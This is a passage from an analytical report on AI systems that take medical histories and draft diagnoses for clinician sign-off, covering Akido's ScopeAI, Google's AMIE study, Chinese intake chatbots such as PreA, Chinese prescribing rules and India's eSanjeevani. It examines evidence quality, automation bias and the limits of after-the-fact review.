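Akido claims that the correct diagnosis is among ScopeAI's top three suggestions 99% of the time. LAist doesn't report how the company decided which diagnosis was correct. If Akido used the diagnosis the doctor signed off on after reading ScopeAI's list, the figure partly measures how readily doctors agree with the software.

A top-three score is also a lenient measure for a system that drafts treatment. The woman in the demonstration might have had heart failure, another possible cause of breathlessness. If heart failure were third on ScopeAI's list, the case would count as a success even though the plan included an inhaler for a lung disease.

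High agreement can also depend on which patients researchers include. Sivanathan and colleagues describe a study of a different, autonomous primary care system, whose leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3% of 1,094 visits. The study included only visits that concerned a single problem and ended in a fairly definite diagnosis, so it left out the ambiguous patients, for whom a second opinion matters most.

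Akido's chief technology officer, Jared Goodner, makes a similar criticism of other companies' tests. He says Akido built its own testing framework to include ambiguous cases and patients with several chronic conditions, and the company reports testing ScopeAI against 203,000 clinical encounters. But if those encounters came from finished medical records, a clinician had already chosen what to ask, so the test cannot show whether ScopeAI would have prompted an assistant to ask the same questions.

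Akido also claims five times more face-to-face time per visit and promises that "a real doctor" will spend more time with each patient. These claims are hard to reconcile with the larger caseloads. If the time and caseload figures applied to the same doctors, and patients visited as often as before, those doctors would spend 8.75 times as long with patients in total. That would fit into the same working week only if they had previously spent about 11% of it or less with patients. The figures may come from different parts of the company, but in visits run by a medical assistant, most of the extra time must be with the assistant.

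The results for homeless patients also vary between accounts:

| Measure | Fierce Healthcare, at the Bay Area launch | Akido, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quick access | Two-thirds see a provider on the day they enrol | 53% have "same-day access" |
| Still in care after six months | 70% | 63% |
| Emergency department visits | Down 40% in some areas | 55% below national rates |

All of these figures come from the company, and their definitions may have changed between the two accounts. The comparison with national rates is weak because Akido's patients differ from the national population in almost every way that affects emergency visits. A better comparison would be with similar homeless patients in the same county without access to the programme.

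No outside researchers appear to have published an evaluation of ScopeAI. The Future Communities Institute is developing measures of the programme's effectiveness, but it is not fully independent because it helped set up the programme and is leading the Bay Area partnership.

### Why an assistant may be better than a wait

Many of these patients would not otherwise see a doctor. LAist cites a University of California survey in which nearly a quarter of homeless Californians could not get medical care they needed in the previous six months. Only 39% had a primary care provider. In Healthcare Innovation's *A Growing Akido Calls Itself ‘First AI-Native Health System’ in U.S*, Akido executive Matt Siegler says that sending a doctor from tent to tent every day is financially unsustainable for most providers. Akido's street programmes run entirely on payments from Medi-Cal, California's public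 insurance for people with low incomes, rather than on grants.

Treatment for opioid addiction is the company's best example. Murali told Fierce Healthcare that eight in ten of the people Akido cares for have a substance use disorder. Medicines for opioid addiction substantially reduce deaths, but an ordinary appointment may be days or weeks away, and a patient might overdose or lose touch with the team while waiting. Akido says it can start patients on these medicines within four hours of first contact. Even an imperfect review may therefore be far safer than waiting for a full consultation.

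An assistant using the software may also do some things better than a hurried doctor. Steve Good runs Five Keys, which planned to introduce ScopeAI in its San Francisco shelters. He expects outreach workers to have time to bond with patients, while a doctor would be rushing to the next one. Dee values the software's consistency, since it "performs the same way every single time." It can include a question about other medicines at every visit, which a tired doctor may forget to ask at the end of the day.

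Consistency is less useful if the questions themselves are wrong for the patient, because then the same omission recurs in every visit.

### Critics of the model

Tenants' rights lawyer Leah Goodridge and physician Oni Blackstock object to the choice of patients. In a Guardian opinion piece quoted by LAist, they write: "We should not experiment on patients who are unhoused or have low incomes." A patient with good insurance can refuse an AI-led visit and see a doctor elsewhere, but someone living in a homeless camp who refuses may not get another visit.

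Akido also uses ScopeAI in ordinary clinics, including for cardiology and endocrinology, so it is not testing the software only on poor people. But its street teams have treated thousands of patients with ScopeAI since 2023, and no independent evaluation has been published.

Brett Feldman, who directs street medicine at USC, has a more practical objection. He recently treated a homeless patient with scabies, a skin infestation, for which he would usually prescribe a shampoo or body wash. The patient had no access to a shower, so Feldman chose tablets, one dose to take immediately and another a week later. He had to decide whether to hand over both doses and risk loss or theft, send the patient to a pharmacy, or try to find the patient again in a week.

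Feldman doubts that AI would have asked about a shower and argues that neither software nor a doctor who had not seen the patient's living situation could have made the decision about the second dose. He told LAist that, in general, the model "would not work for this population."

His example is a strong argument against treating the diagnosis as the whole task, because ScopeAI could have named scabies correctly and still recommended a treatment the patient could not use. It is a weaker argument against having an assistant run the visit, since the assistant sits with the patient and may know the camp better than any doctor. An experienced outreach worker might well mention the missing shower, but the worker has to know that it matters to the prescription and have a way to enter it in the software.

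Another risk is that doctors start signing off drafts without checking them carefully. No published evidence shows whether this has happened at Akido, but the doctor has hundreds of patients, and accepting a complete draft takes less work than changing it. In the experiment on drafted replies to patients, doctors often missed errors even though they had no real patients waiting.

Akido mainly replies that patients get care and medicine sooner, and that a licensed clinician still reviews every recommendation. It has also set up an AI Clinical Advisory Council of clinicians, patient advocates, health equity specialists and insurance leaders, which an article in Healthcare Innovation describes as independent. How much the council protects patients will depend on whether its members can see records of errors, publish their findings and stop a rollout. The article does not mention any of these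 powers.

Stella Tran, who researches AI companies for a California Health Care Foundation investment fund, argues that keeping such tools from poor patients is also risky, because if their clinics don't take part in testing, wealthier communities will get the benefits. But she warns that software that is accurate for patients in Los Angeles may work less well in the Bay Area.

The access argument justifies trying the model, but it also makes careful follow-up more important. Feldman points out that homeless patients often have no easy way to contact the doctor if a medicine causes problems. By Akido's latest figures, 37% of patients have left care after six months. Some will have recovered or moved into housing, but others may have been harmed without anyone at the company knowing.

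### When nobody asks the question

A doctor who examines a patient can notice errors in the notes and also find things the notes leave out. A reviewer who works only from the draft summary is much less able to find omissions. If the medical assistant never asked whether a woman with abdominal pain might be pregnant, the summary may not mention pregnancy, and the rest of it can still be accurate and well argued.

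A simple formula shows the limit:

share of mistakes caught = q × s

Here q is the share of mistakes for which the record contains a clue, and s is the share of those that the reviewer notices and corrects. Suppose the record contains a clue to 80% of the mistakes and a hurried doctor catches half of those. Review then catches 40% of all mistakes. A more careful doctor who catches 90% of the mistakes with a clue would catch 72% of all mistakes, but even a perfect reviewer cannot catch more than 80% without going back to the patient.

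Experienced doctors can do somewhat better because they know which questions to expect. For abdominal pain, a doctor may notice that the notes don't mention pregnancy and telephone the patient. Sivanathan and colleagues call this "reasoning from silence". It is much easier for standard questions than for Feldman's question about the shower. It also takes time, because the reviewer has to compare the draft with what a good history would contain.

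A summary can also hide the difference between a symptom the patient denied and one that nobody mentioned. It should include "no chest pain" only if someone asked about it. ScopeAI transcribes the interview, so a doctor with access to the transcript could check, but reading a long conversation would use up much of the time the system is supposed to save. A short list of important questions the medical assistant did not ask would be quicker to review.

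A transcript doesn't record a patient's yellow skin, confusion or smell of alcohol unless somebody mentions it aloud. Medical assistants can pass these observations on to the doctor, which is one reason to give them a free-text box and encourage them to disagree with the software.

### Google's test of review after the visit

Google tested a similar arrangement with simulated patients. AMIE, its conversational diagnostic system, interviewed the patient, and a doctor who had not taken part reviewed the case afterwards. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the design, which was meant to avoid live supervision because it takes up too much of doctors' time. For example, a general practitioner supervising Mo, a medical chatbot from the telehealth company Alan, has to rate every reply within 15 minutes.

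The version of AMIE in the study had guardrails that let it take a history but not give the patient a diagnosis or personal treatment advice. One part of the system first gathered a general history, then drew up possible diagnoses and asked questions to distinguish between them. Before finishing, it summarised the conversation and asked the patient to correct any mistakes. A second part checked each reply for medical advice before the patient saw it. A third part wrote the clinical note and a draft message to the patient.

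The reviewing doctor saw the full transcript, the note and the draft message side by side, and could edit the note and message. The doctor then either sent the message or asked for a follow-up consultation.

Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. They performed each scenario three times by text chat, once with AMIE, once with an early-career doctor, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, who in many American clinics works under a doctor's supervision. The human clinicians had to follow the same rule against giving advice as AMIE. Twenty doctors with more experience reviewed the cases without knowing who had conducted the interviews, and independent doctors then rated the results.

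| | AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed warning signs covered in the interview | 64.2% | 51.7% | 40.0% |
| Leading diagnosis correct, as marked by an AI grader | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewer accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Reviewer's edits improved the diagnosis | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |
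| Good overall quality after review | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

AMIE did better than both groups, but the reviewing doctors' edits made its diagnoses better in 4 of the 60 scenarios and worse in 13. Independent raters considered the reviewer's final decision appropriate in only half of the AMIE cases. They thought the doctor had failed to edit the message properly in 43.3% of cases, and that there was too little information to send one in the remaining 6.7%.

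Some of the apparent damage may not be real. Vedadi and colleagues note that a draft that starts with a high score has more room to fall. Doctors also shortened AMIE's long notes, often by deleting its justification of the diagnoses, which could lower a rating without making the patient's care worse. Some edited the notes to suit billing or other clinicians, as well as for medical accuracy.

The doctors were better at removing false statements. AMIE invented or misreported details in 12.5% of its notes, a rate similar to or lower than that of the human clinicians. In one case it missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated gallbladder inflammation less likely. The researchers reviewed examples and found that doctors consistently corrected such errors. A doctor with a transcript can find a symptom that the note left out, but not one that the patient never had a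 chance to mention.

AMIE missed more than a third of the ten warning signs examiners listed for each scenario. Vedadi and colleagues caution that good clinicians would not normally ask about all ten, so this figure does not measure dangerous omissions. Some of the missing answers could still have changed a decision, and reviewers had no quick way to get them. Several told the researchers they wanted more flexible ways to contact the patient or arrange urgent care.

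Reviewing an AMIE case took doctors about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. At that rate, a doctor could handle about two-thirds more cases, close to the increase in caseload that Akido reports. But that saving is relative to typed consultations, and typing is slow. Even if a text consultation took only ten minutes, the review would take six, at least twice as long as a whole visit in the rural Punjab health centres. Reviewers also found the editing mentally demanding, and AMIE's long notes took slightly longer to review than the human clinicians' notes.

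The human clinicians were at a disadvantage because they had no special training in typed interviews, and doctors in particular are used to explaining their thinking to patients as they go. The results do not show that AMIE takes a better history than a doctor who can speak to and examine the patient. Google's parent company, Alphabet, funded the study and employed its authors.

Actors are also easier patients than sick people because they know their story, can type it clearly and are not worried about their own health. The actors strongly preferred AMIE to the human clinicians, but *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) reports that real patients in Google's later clinical trial rated AMIE's empathy considerably lower than actors had. It also reports that physical examination lagged well behind the other skills tested.

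### An AI-first clinic in Al-Ahsa

In April 2025, the Shanghai company Synyi AI and the Saudi hospital company Almoosa Health Group opened a pilot clinic in Al-Ahsa, in eastern Saudi Arabia, where software does even more of the consultation. Patients describe their symptoms on a tablet to a virtual doctor, Dr. Hua, which asks follow-up questions. Ata's *Inside Saudi Arabia's AI doctor clinic* explains that it also analyses heart tracings and X-rays that human staff help to take. The software then drafts a diagnosis and treatment. According to EnterpriseAM, citing Bloomberg, a human doctor signs the plan without seeing the patient, and other doctors are on standby for emergencies.

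The clinic has a much narrower scope than Akido's street teams. According to The Decoder's *A Tencent-backed startup has brought an AI doctor to the clinic*, the clinic started with about 30 respiratory conditions, such as asthma and sore throats, and Synyi AI planned to extend the list to about 50, including stomach and skin diseases.

A short list of conditions makes testing easier, but patients arrive with symptoms that may have causes outside the list. A cough may come from asthma, but it can also come from heart failure or a blood clot in the lung. The software therefore has to recognise when a patient has a condition it is not supposed to treat, and the doctor who signs the plan has to trust that it asked the right questions.

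*World's 1st AI doctor clinic launches in Saudi Arabia* (Ismail, 2025) reports that Synyi AI claimed an error rate below 0.3% in testing. The launch coverage doesn't explain what counted as an error or who checked. Even if the figure is right, a reviewer would read more than 300 sound plans on average before reaching a wrong one, and it is difficult to stay alert for that long, especially when each plan looks much like the last.

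The pilot was meant to produce data for regulatory approval in Saudi Arabia, and treatment was free during the trial. Synyi AI and Almoosa do not appear to have published results since. To confirm the claimed error rate in practice, doctors would have to examine patients independently and compare their conclusions with the software's. Even if they found no errors, they would need to check about 1,000 visits to be reasonably confident that the rate was below 0.3%.

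## Chatbots that question patients before the doctor does in Chinese hospitals

A patient who has answered an intake chatbot's questions sees a doctor a few minutes later, and the doctor can ask anything the software missed. A doctor who signs off a plan after the visit cannot easily do this. Chinese hospitals have good reason to want such a chatbot. Many patients go straight to a hospital specialist without seeing a primary care doctor, so the specialist has no referral letter. Chinese hospitals also received 4.26 billion visits in 2023, 11.5% more than the year before, according to Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*.

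### Questions in the waiting room

Tao and colleagues built a chatbot called PreA, short for "pre-assessment", which runs on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. While waiting, the patient or a relative opens it on a phone and answers by voice or text. The screen resembles WeChat, the messaging app that many Chinese patients use to register and pay at hospitals. PreA asks about symptoms, past illnesses and family history, and simplifies its wording for people who read with difficulty. It is designed to finish within eight to ten exchanges, which took about three and a half minutes in the trial.

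PreA then writes the specialist a report containing the patient's history, one to three possible diagnoses with evidence for and against each, suggested tests and treatment, and a brief summary. Doctors in the trial read it on the patient's phone just before the consultation. The researchers chose this arrangement so that nobody could paste the text into the electronic medical record.

Specialists spent an average of 15 seconds on the report, enough to read perhaps 50 words, such as the summary and the names of the diagnoses, but probably not the evidence for and against them. Doctors who skip that evidence see only the suggested diagnoses, though the developers included it to reduce anchoring, the tendency to hold on to the first explanation one meets.

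### The trial in Guilin and Pingliang

Tao and colleagues tested PreA from February to April 2025 at two teaching hospitals in western China, one in Guilin and one in Pingliang. The trial involved 111 specialists in 24 disciplines. The researchers randomly assigned 2,138 patients or accompanying relatives to use PreA alone, use it with help from a medical assistant, or not use it. They analysed results for 2,069. For patients in the group without PreA, the specialist received a report that gave only the patient's age and sex.

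| | PreA alone | No PreA |
|---|---|---|
| Average consultation | 3.14 minutes | 4.41 minutes |
| Report's help in coordinating care, rated by the doctor (1–5) | 3.69 | 1.73 |
| Ease of communication, rated by the patient (1–5) | 3.99 | 3.44 |
| Doctor's attentiveness, rated by the patient (1–5) | 3.87 | 3.36 |
| Satisfaction, rated by the patient (1–5) | 3.99 | 3.41 |

Consultations were 28.7% shorter with PreA (95% confidence interval 22.7 to 34.8%). Help from an assistant made no clear difference to their length, and consultations with that help averaged 3.17 minutes. Tao and colleagues conclude that PreA can work without staff. That may be true for the people in the trial, but participants had to be able to communicate by mobile phone, and the researchers excluded patients with psychological disorders. So the people who would struggle most with a chatbot were less likely to take part.

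The ratings are weaker evidence than the consultation times. In the peer-reviewed commentary *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Basu (2026) points out that patients knew whether they had used the chatbot and that doctors could easily tell a full report from one with only age and sex. Almost any structured report would look helpful compared with one that brief. The paper also describes the rise in the coordination score as a 113% increase, which sounds larger than two points on a five-point scale. Basu considers the consultation times the most robust of the three main results because they came from the chatbot platform and hospital records.

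The trial also has commercial ties. WeChat AI, part of the technology company Tencent, provided computing and technical support. Basu reports that the developers are discussing commercial licences and plan to develop PreA as a regulated medical device.

### Where the saved minutes went

Each consultation was 76 seconds shorter with PreA, but doctors spent about 11 seconds longer reading the report beforehand, so they saved a little over a minute per patient. Patients spent more time overall, with 3.5 minutes on the chatbot and 3.1 with the doctor, for a total of 6.6 minutes compared with 4.4 without PreA. Basu describes this as moving effort onto patients. The extra effort is a small burden for someone who would otherwise sit idle for half an hour, but a larger one for someone who is in pain or cannot type.

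In this trial, the saved minute appears to have gone to seeing more patients rather than to longer physical examinations or better explanations. Participating specialists saw an average of 28.5 patients per shift, 15.3% more than the 24.8 seen by similar specialists who did not take part. The researchers matched the two groups by specialty, shift and seniority, among other things, but did not assign doctors at random, so the participating specialists may have been faster or busier to begin with.

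By a rough calculation, PreA could account for the difference only if specialists saw all their PreA patients in one shift. The trial had about 12 of these patients per specialist. Seeing all 12 in one shift would have saved about 16 minutes of consultation time, enough for about four more patients. If the 12 came over several shifts, PreA saved too little time in each to explain the increase.

For waiting times, Tao and colleagues chose a different set of comparison doctors and matched them to the participating doctors on the number of patients per shift. The participating doctors' patients waited about as long as the comparison doctors' patients (34 and 35 minutes). Because of the matching, this result cannot support the paper's claim that waits were similar even though the participating doctors saw more people.

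Seeing more patients per shift can improve safety in a hospital where people leave without being seen. But doctors also have PreA's summary to question, and they have less time to do it in a consultation of 3.1 minutes than in one of 4.4. Patients reported that doctors were more attentive in these shorter consultations. Some may have felt better prepared after talking to PreA, and others may have given higher ratings because it was new to them. Patients with high incomes and those in children's departments did not report a clear improvement in attentiveness.

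### Whether the report swayed the doctor

Tao and colleagues looked for signs that doctors had adopted PreA's conclusions without thinking for themselves. They trained a classifier to tell the notes of 576 visits with PreA from those of 300 visits without it. The classifier did no better than chance, which they call "compelling evidence" that doctors did not directly adopt what the chatbot wrote.

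It is good evidence that doctors did not copy the report wholesale, which the phone arrangement had already made difficult, but much weaker evidence about anchoring. Suppose PreA's leading diagnosis was wrong in 5% of visits and doctors accepted it in half of those. About 14 of the 576 notes would then contain a mistaken diagnosis because of PreA. Each would look like an ordinary note, so a classifier of this kind would probably miss it.

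In a second check, the researchers compared the notes section by section and found no significant differences. But for diagnoses, tests and treatments, they only counted how many the doctor had recorded, so a wrong diagnosis, such as gastritis for a heart attack, would count the same as a correct one.

Doctors' own answers suggest that the report did affect their thinking. Of the 111 specialists, 72 called PreA useful for clinical decisions, and 63 of those 72 named its preliminary diagnoses among its most valuable features. A suggested diagnosis can help by confirming what a doctor already thinks, which would not show in the notes. But if suggestions sometimes correct a doctor's judgment, they can also mislead it, and the trial could not detect either effect.

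PreA's reports and the doctors' notes substantially agreed on the diagnosis in 66.7% of visits. They openly disagreed in only a few per cent, and in more than a quarter the doctor had left the diagnosis blank. Agreement is a poor measure of accuracy because the doctors had read PreA's suggestions first. Visits also counted as agreement if PreA had listed accepted alternatives alongside other diagnoses.

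Expert reviewers rated the quality of PreA's diagnoses 4.49 out of 5 and that of the doctors' 2.49. According to the paper's text, these scores cover only visits in which PreA and the doctor agreed or the doctor's notes were blank. Blank notes lower the doctors' average, and excluding disagreements removes the visits where a wrong suggestion from PreA would be easiest to find.

The trial did not compare diagnoses with an independent standard or count missed diagnoses, repeat visits or harm to patients. It measured none of the four quantities in the formula for net change in harmful errors. Basu wants a trial that counts how often the chatbot omits an important finding, invents one or anchors the doctor. Until then, Basu recommends PreA only as an aid under a clinician's supervision.

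Suggested tests and medicines deserve the same scrutiny as suggested diagnoses. The University of New South Wales (UNSW, 2025) reports an experiment that tested ERNIE Bot, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, in 384 simulated consultations for asthma or unstable angina, a dangerous form of heart pain. It reached the right diagnosis in 77.3% of cases and recommended correct medication in 94.3%, better than Chinese primary care providers. But it recommended unnecessary laboratory tests in 91.9% of cases and inappropriate medicines in 57.8%.

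A doctor who reads such advice in 15 seconds could easily order an unnecessary test. In the PreA trial, doctors did not record significantly more tests or treatments with the chatbot than without it. This is somewhat reassuring, but PreA runs on a different model, and the number of tests and treatments doesn't show whether they were the right ones.

*AI pre-consultation support in outpatient clinics* (Chitla, Cui and Li, 2026) describes another Chinese experiment, a registered trial that should be able to test anchoring more directly. It has three groups: standard intake, AI intake, and AI intake plus a complete draft note with a proposed diagnosis and treatment plan. Doctors can accept the note, change it or write their own. PreA's trial combined the effects of a better history and a suggested answer, and comparing the second and third groups would separate them. The outcomes include consultation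 length, number of patients seen, and distortions in doctors' decisions. *Generative AI in Outpatient Healthcare* (Chen, 2025) describes a simpler registered experiment at one Chinese hospital, which gives some patients an LLM before the visit and studies how this changes their doctors' decisions.

### What patients do not manage to say

Like a draft for later sign-off, an intake summary can leave out something the patient never mentioned. PreA's limit of about ten exchanges keeps the conversation short enough for a waiting room but also limits how many questions the chatbot can ask. The trial did not measure how often PreA's reports missed something important.

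A second trial, published on the same day and with several of the same researchers, is more informative about how well people explain themselves to a chatbot. *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested P&P Care, a different chatbot that talks to people in their communities about their health. No specialist was waiting to read its report. It too runs on GPT-4o mini, and patients, carers and community health workers helped design it.

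Many of the people who helped design the chatbot did not know how to begin a conversation with one. One told the researchers, "I worry that I fail to provide the correct information." The team therefore made video lessons of up to 30 seconds on how to start, manage and end the conversation. The trial's 2,113 participants, 59% of them rural, came from 11 provinces. All used the chatbot, and the researchers randomly chose about half to receive the lessons first.

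The main outcome was how well participants understood their own health needs, which evaluators judged from the transcripts. Participants who had the lessons scored 2.95, and the others scored 2.34. Their conversations were also longer, at about 1,500 Chinese words compared with 1,220. But the two groups rated their own understanding almost equally (3.79 and 3.72), and both rated it higher than the evaluators did. Patients who have left out something important may therefore think they have explained themselves well, so asking them to confirm the summary will not always reveal what is missing.

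The lessons helped rural participants less (a gain of 0.53 points) than urban ones (0.73). Li and colleagues also warn that the voice system represents some regional variants poorly, although it covers more than 200 dialects. In an early pilot in the mountains of Sichuan and Chongqing, only four of ten people completed the consultation, mainly because of poor connections, which the team later worked around. An intake chatbot could therefore produce the least detailed histories for the patients who most need careful ones.

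The trial had no group that saw a doctor in the usual way because doctors were too scarce and many did not want the researchers to record them. Instead, the team compared the chatbot's conversations with 110 recordings from clinics and 110 consultations from a telemedicine website. For diagnosis, evaluators gave P&P Care with lessons 4.13 out of 5, the clinics 2.86 and the telemedicine doctors 2.30.

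These figures are weak evidence about who makes better diagnoses. The comparison was not randomized, and in 39% of the recorded visits clinicians had physically assessed the patient, which a transcript can only partly capture. Li and colleagues report that all of the chatbot's responses were safe and free of hallucinations, which is surprising across more than 21,000 conversational turns. Automatic filters that made the chatbot rewrite any reply that failed a check may partly explain this result.

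A chatbot trained on hurried consultations can reproduce the doctors' shortcuts, even though it is under no time pressure. Tao and colleagues trained a version of PreA on 515 recorded primary care consultations, with average lengths between 1.6 and 4.0 minutes, and compared it with the original on 300 simulated patients. The trained version gave no diagnosis in 30% of cases and failed to suggest needed tests in 39%. It also omitted basic history, sometimes even the patient's age and sex, and copied the doctors' unfriendly tone.

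The two trials therefore tested only indirectly whether an intake summary anchors the doctor's judgment, and they barely tested whether it omits information. They provide somewhat better evidence on the third danger, that shorter consultations lead doctors to see more patients.

### From waiting rooms to pharmacies

Intake chatbots are already in ordinary use, sometimes without the PreA trial's precaution against copying. *AI+医疗,前景可期更需厘清边界*, a Chinese newspaper article by Yang and Lu on the limits of medical AI, describes a mother answering questions about her child's symptoms and medicines on a screen at Jinan Central Hospital. The paediatrician, Wu Lei, says she can import the answers into her system with one click and that this makes conversations more efficient. But if an answer is incorrect, the error also goes into the record, where the next doctor may assume a colleague has checked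 it.

Chinese authorities have encouraged the use of chatbots for intake questioning, which an official guide from November 2024 lists among 84 uses of AI in health care. Hospitals also began to install general-purpose LLMs. By March 2025, interest in DeepSeek, a Chinese model, had led an institute of the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences to convene experts on how medical institutions should deploy it, according to Shenzhen Health Commission's *《医学人工智能治理综合评价指标体系》解读*.

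Online clinics use AI even more heavily. *AI赋能千行百业一线观察│AI诊疗（上）* (Yang, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, relies on companies for its figures and its descriptions of their systems. JD Health, the medical arm of an online retailer, has an AI doctor that answers questions around the clock, takes histories and analyses symptoms. It also offers "digital doubles" of more than 1,500 hospital specialists for follow-up visits and chronic illness. The company says its partner doctors can see three to five more complex cases a day.

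Another platform, Future Doctor, sorts patients into four levels. AI conducts the first interview, staff doctors handle common illnesses with AI, hospital specialists handle harder cases, and expert teams take the most serious. Its founder, Wang Shirui, says a human doctor reviews and confirms every AI output and bears final responsibility. The platform delivered 2.3 million services in the past year.

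The Xinhua report, like the coverage of Akido, does not give the length of a review. At one minute each, 2.3 million reviews would occupy about 20 full-time doctors, and at five minutes about 100. A company could honestly say that doctors confirm everything whether each review took five minutes, one minute or three seconds.

A third company, whose name translates as Good Doctor Cloud Medical, says its AI serves about 10,000 small clinics and produces more than 30,000 records and diagnostic reports a day. That is about three per clinic, so many visits presumably happen without the AI. Its pharmacy service is active in more than 3,000 shops and generates over 10,000 prescriptions a day. The report does not explain what part AI or a doctor plays in writing them.

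Some doctors quoted in the same report set narrower limits on AI's role. Hong Guobin, who heads the imaging department of a hospital in Guangzhou, says that AI has cut the time for a first reading of scans by 40% and reduced missed lung nodules by about 18%. He compares it to a magnifying glass with an alarm and insists that the final diagnosis is the doctor's. His department's task is easier to supervise than an intake interview, though, because the radiologist can look at the same scan as the AI, while a doctor reading an intake summary did not hear the conversation.

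Many people now consult an AI before they go to a hospital. Guangming Daily's *AI热潮下医患问诊之变与辨* (2026) describes parents in Beijing who asked an AI about their child's fever in the early hours. They followed its advice to watch the child at home, and the fever fell by morning, so they avoided a trip to the emergency department. If the advice had been wrong, no doctor would have been there to notice.

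### What Chinese rules forbid

China's main rules on AI in online care predate the current chatbots. By the end of 2021 the country had more than 1,700 internet hospitals, and *互联网诊疗监管细则公布* (2022), a newspaper account of the rules, describes how some customers chose a medicine first and got a prescription to match it afterwards. The National Health Commission's *互联网诊疗监管细则（试行）* (2022), trial rules for supervising online care, responded with several requirements:

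- Doctors must verify their identity before seeing patients, and neither other people nor AI software may impersonate or replace them.
- The doctor who sees the patient must personally issue the prescription. The rules strictly forbid using AI to generate prescriptions automatically.
- Nobody may supply a medicine before the doctor has prescribed it, and doctors' pay may not depend on drug sales.
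- Patients must show records of an earlier definite diagnosis. If the doctor finds that the problem is new or has changed, the online consultation must stop and the patient must go to a physical clinic.

The last requirement may protect patients more than the ban on AI prescriptions, because it keeps patients with new and unclear illnesses away from online doctors, who cannot examine them. Failing to ask a question is most dangerous with these illnesses.

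The rules do not define "automatically", so it is unclear whether a doctor may approve an AI-drafted prescription after looking at it for three seconds. A strict reading would forbid this, while a lenient one would allow almost any system with an approval button. The rules also cover only online care, so they do not directly govern a chatbot like PreA, whose patients then see a specialist in person.

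Local authorities have repeated the ban. Beijing included it in a draft rule in August 2023 (Liang, 2023, China Daily). In February 2025, health officials in Hunan province told online clinics that they must not use AI to generate prescriptions and must send prescriptions through a provincial system. The wording of the Hunan ban closely follows the national rule of three years earlier, although Radio Free Asia's *Officials in China’s Hunan ban online doctors from using AI prescriptions* (2025) presented it as new.

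In October 2025, five government bodies signed a newer national plan, published in the National Health Commission's official gazette, *国家卫生健康委员会公报* (2025). Under the plan, hospitals in the top two of China's three levels are to offer patients intake questioning by AI, along with automated appointments and follow-up. The plan also calls for AI to assist diagnosis and treatment in nearly all primary care by 2030. Primary care includes community and village clinics, according to Xinhua's *Chinese authorities call for broader AI application in health sector* (2025).

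The plan calls for AI to check prescriptions before pharmacists fill them and does not mention AI writing them, which is consistent with the prescribing ban. It also calls for risk-based standards, registration of medical LLMs, testing and continuous monitoring, but leaves the details for later. It does not set a maximum error rate for an intake chatbot or a minimum time for a doctor to review the chatbot's summary. Its targets concern how widely hospitals use AI, so a hospital can meet them without knowing whether its chatbot omits important symptoms.

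Regions have begun to write their own plans. Xinjiang Health Commission's *自治区鼓励推动“人工智能+医疗卫生”建设应用发展实施方案（2026-2028年）* aims to make AI-assisted diagnosis routine in primary care and to set up central offices that check prescriptions for county clinics. These offices could provide a useful second check because their staff are not seeing a patient while others wait. Zhitong Finance (2025) reports that Beijing's plan of December 2025 prohibits AI from "completely replacing" clinicians' professional judgement, though that wording could still allow software to do nearly all the work.

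### How inspectors could catch a rubber stamp

The Hunan notice and the Beijing draft are instructions to clinics and don't show how often officials catch or punish violators. The 2022 rules require each province to run a platform for monitoring online clinics, which must connect to it and make every step of a consultation traceable. The province collects medical records, prescriptions, complaints and reports of safety incidents, and sets deadlines for clinics to correct problems. Fujian Health Commission's *福建省互联网诊疗监管实施办法（试行）* (2024) implements these requirements in that province. The national rules set no separate penalty for AI-generated prescriptions and refer violations to existing medical laws.

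It is hard for an inspector to tell from a finished prescription alone who wrote it, because it carries the doctor's name whether the doctor spent five minutes on it or merely clicked. The national list of data that provinces should focus on does not include how long the doctor took. However, clinics must keep chats, audio and video from online consultations for at least three years, and inspectors could use these to measure the time between the patient's last answer and the prescription. A doctor who regularly issues prescriptions within seconds of that answer, for many patients in a row, is probably not reviewing them.

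## Diagnosis suggestions in India's national telemedicine service

eSanjeevani, India's national telemedicine service, connects patients with doctors elsewhere over the internet. Since 2023, its software has also suggested diagnoses to those doctors. The service handles 250,000 to 300,000 consultations a day and passed a total of 500 million in September 2026, according to IANS's *India’s 'eSanjeevani' crosses 50 crore teleconsultations* (2026) (a crore is ten million). At that size, a fault too rare for any one clinic to notice could harm thousands of people.

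### From complaint to prescription

*Adoption and utilization of India's eSanjeevani national telemedicine service* found that health workers assisted more than 93% of consultations up to September 2023. In these consultations, the patient goes to a local government health centre, where a community health officer, who is not a doctor, sets up the call. The doctor sits in a larger hospital or a medical college, according to a reply in the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of India's parliament. Other patients connect directly from home.

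The software first asks about the patient's complaint. Medical professionals wrote the fixed rules that determine each question. If the patient has a fever, for example, the form asks how long it has lasted, how it began and what other symptoms there are. Wadhwani AI, an Indian non-profit, developed this part with the health ministry and described it in *Clinical Decision Support System (CDSS) for eSanjeevani*, its application to the prize programme MIT Solve in about 2023.

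The answers then go to a statistical model, which at the time of the application used gradient boosting and was not an LLM. Gradient boosting combines many small decision trees, each of which corrects some of the errors of the trees before it. The model scores each disease it covers, and the doctor sees a ranked list of the highest-scoring ones. Further rules can withhold this list, on the principle that "no output" is better than a "wrong output".

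| Step | Who carries it out | Who can correct a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Recording the complaint | Patient, usually with a health officer | Either of them, or the doctor by asking again |
| Suggesting diagnoses | The model | The doctor, by rejecting the suggestions |
| Diagnosis and prescription | The doctor | The doctor, if the patient or officer raises a doubt |

This is safer in one respect than Akido's sign-off after the visit, because the doctor speaks to the patient before deciding. The health officer is also in the room and can take measurements. IMPRI's *eSanjeevani* reports that a 2023 upgrade linked the service to diagnostic devices in health centres. But the doctor can't press on a painful abdomen, and a ranked list may influence the doctor before the conversation has properly begun. Descriptions of the system mention only the doctor seeing the list, so the patient and health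 officer probably can't object to it.

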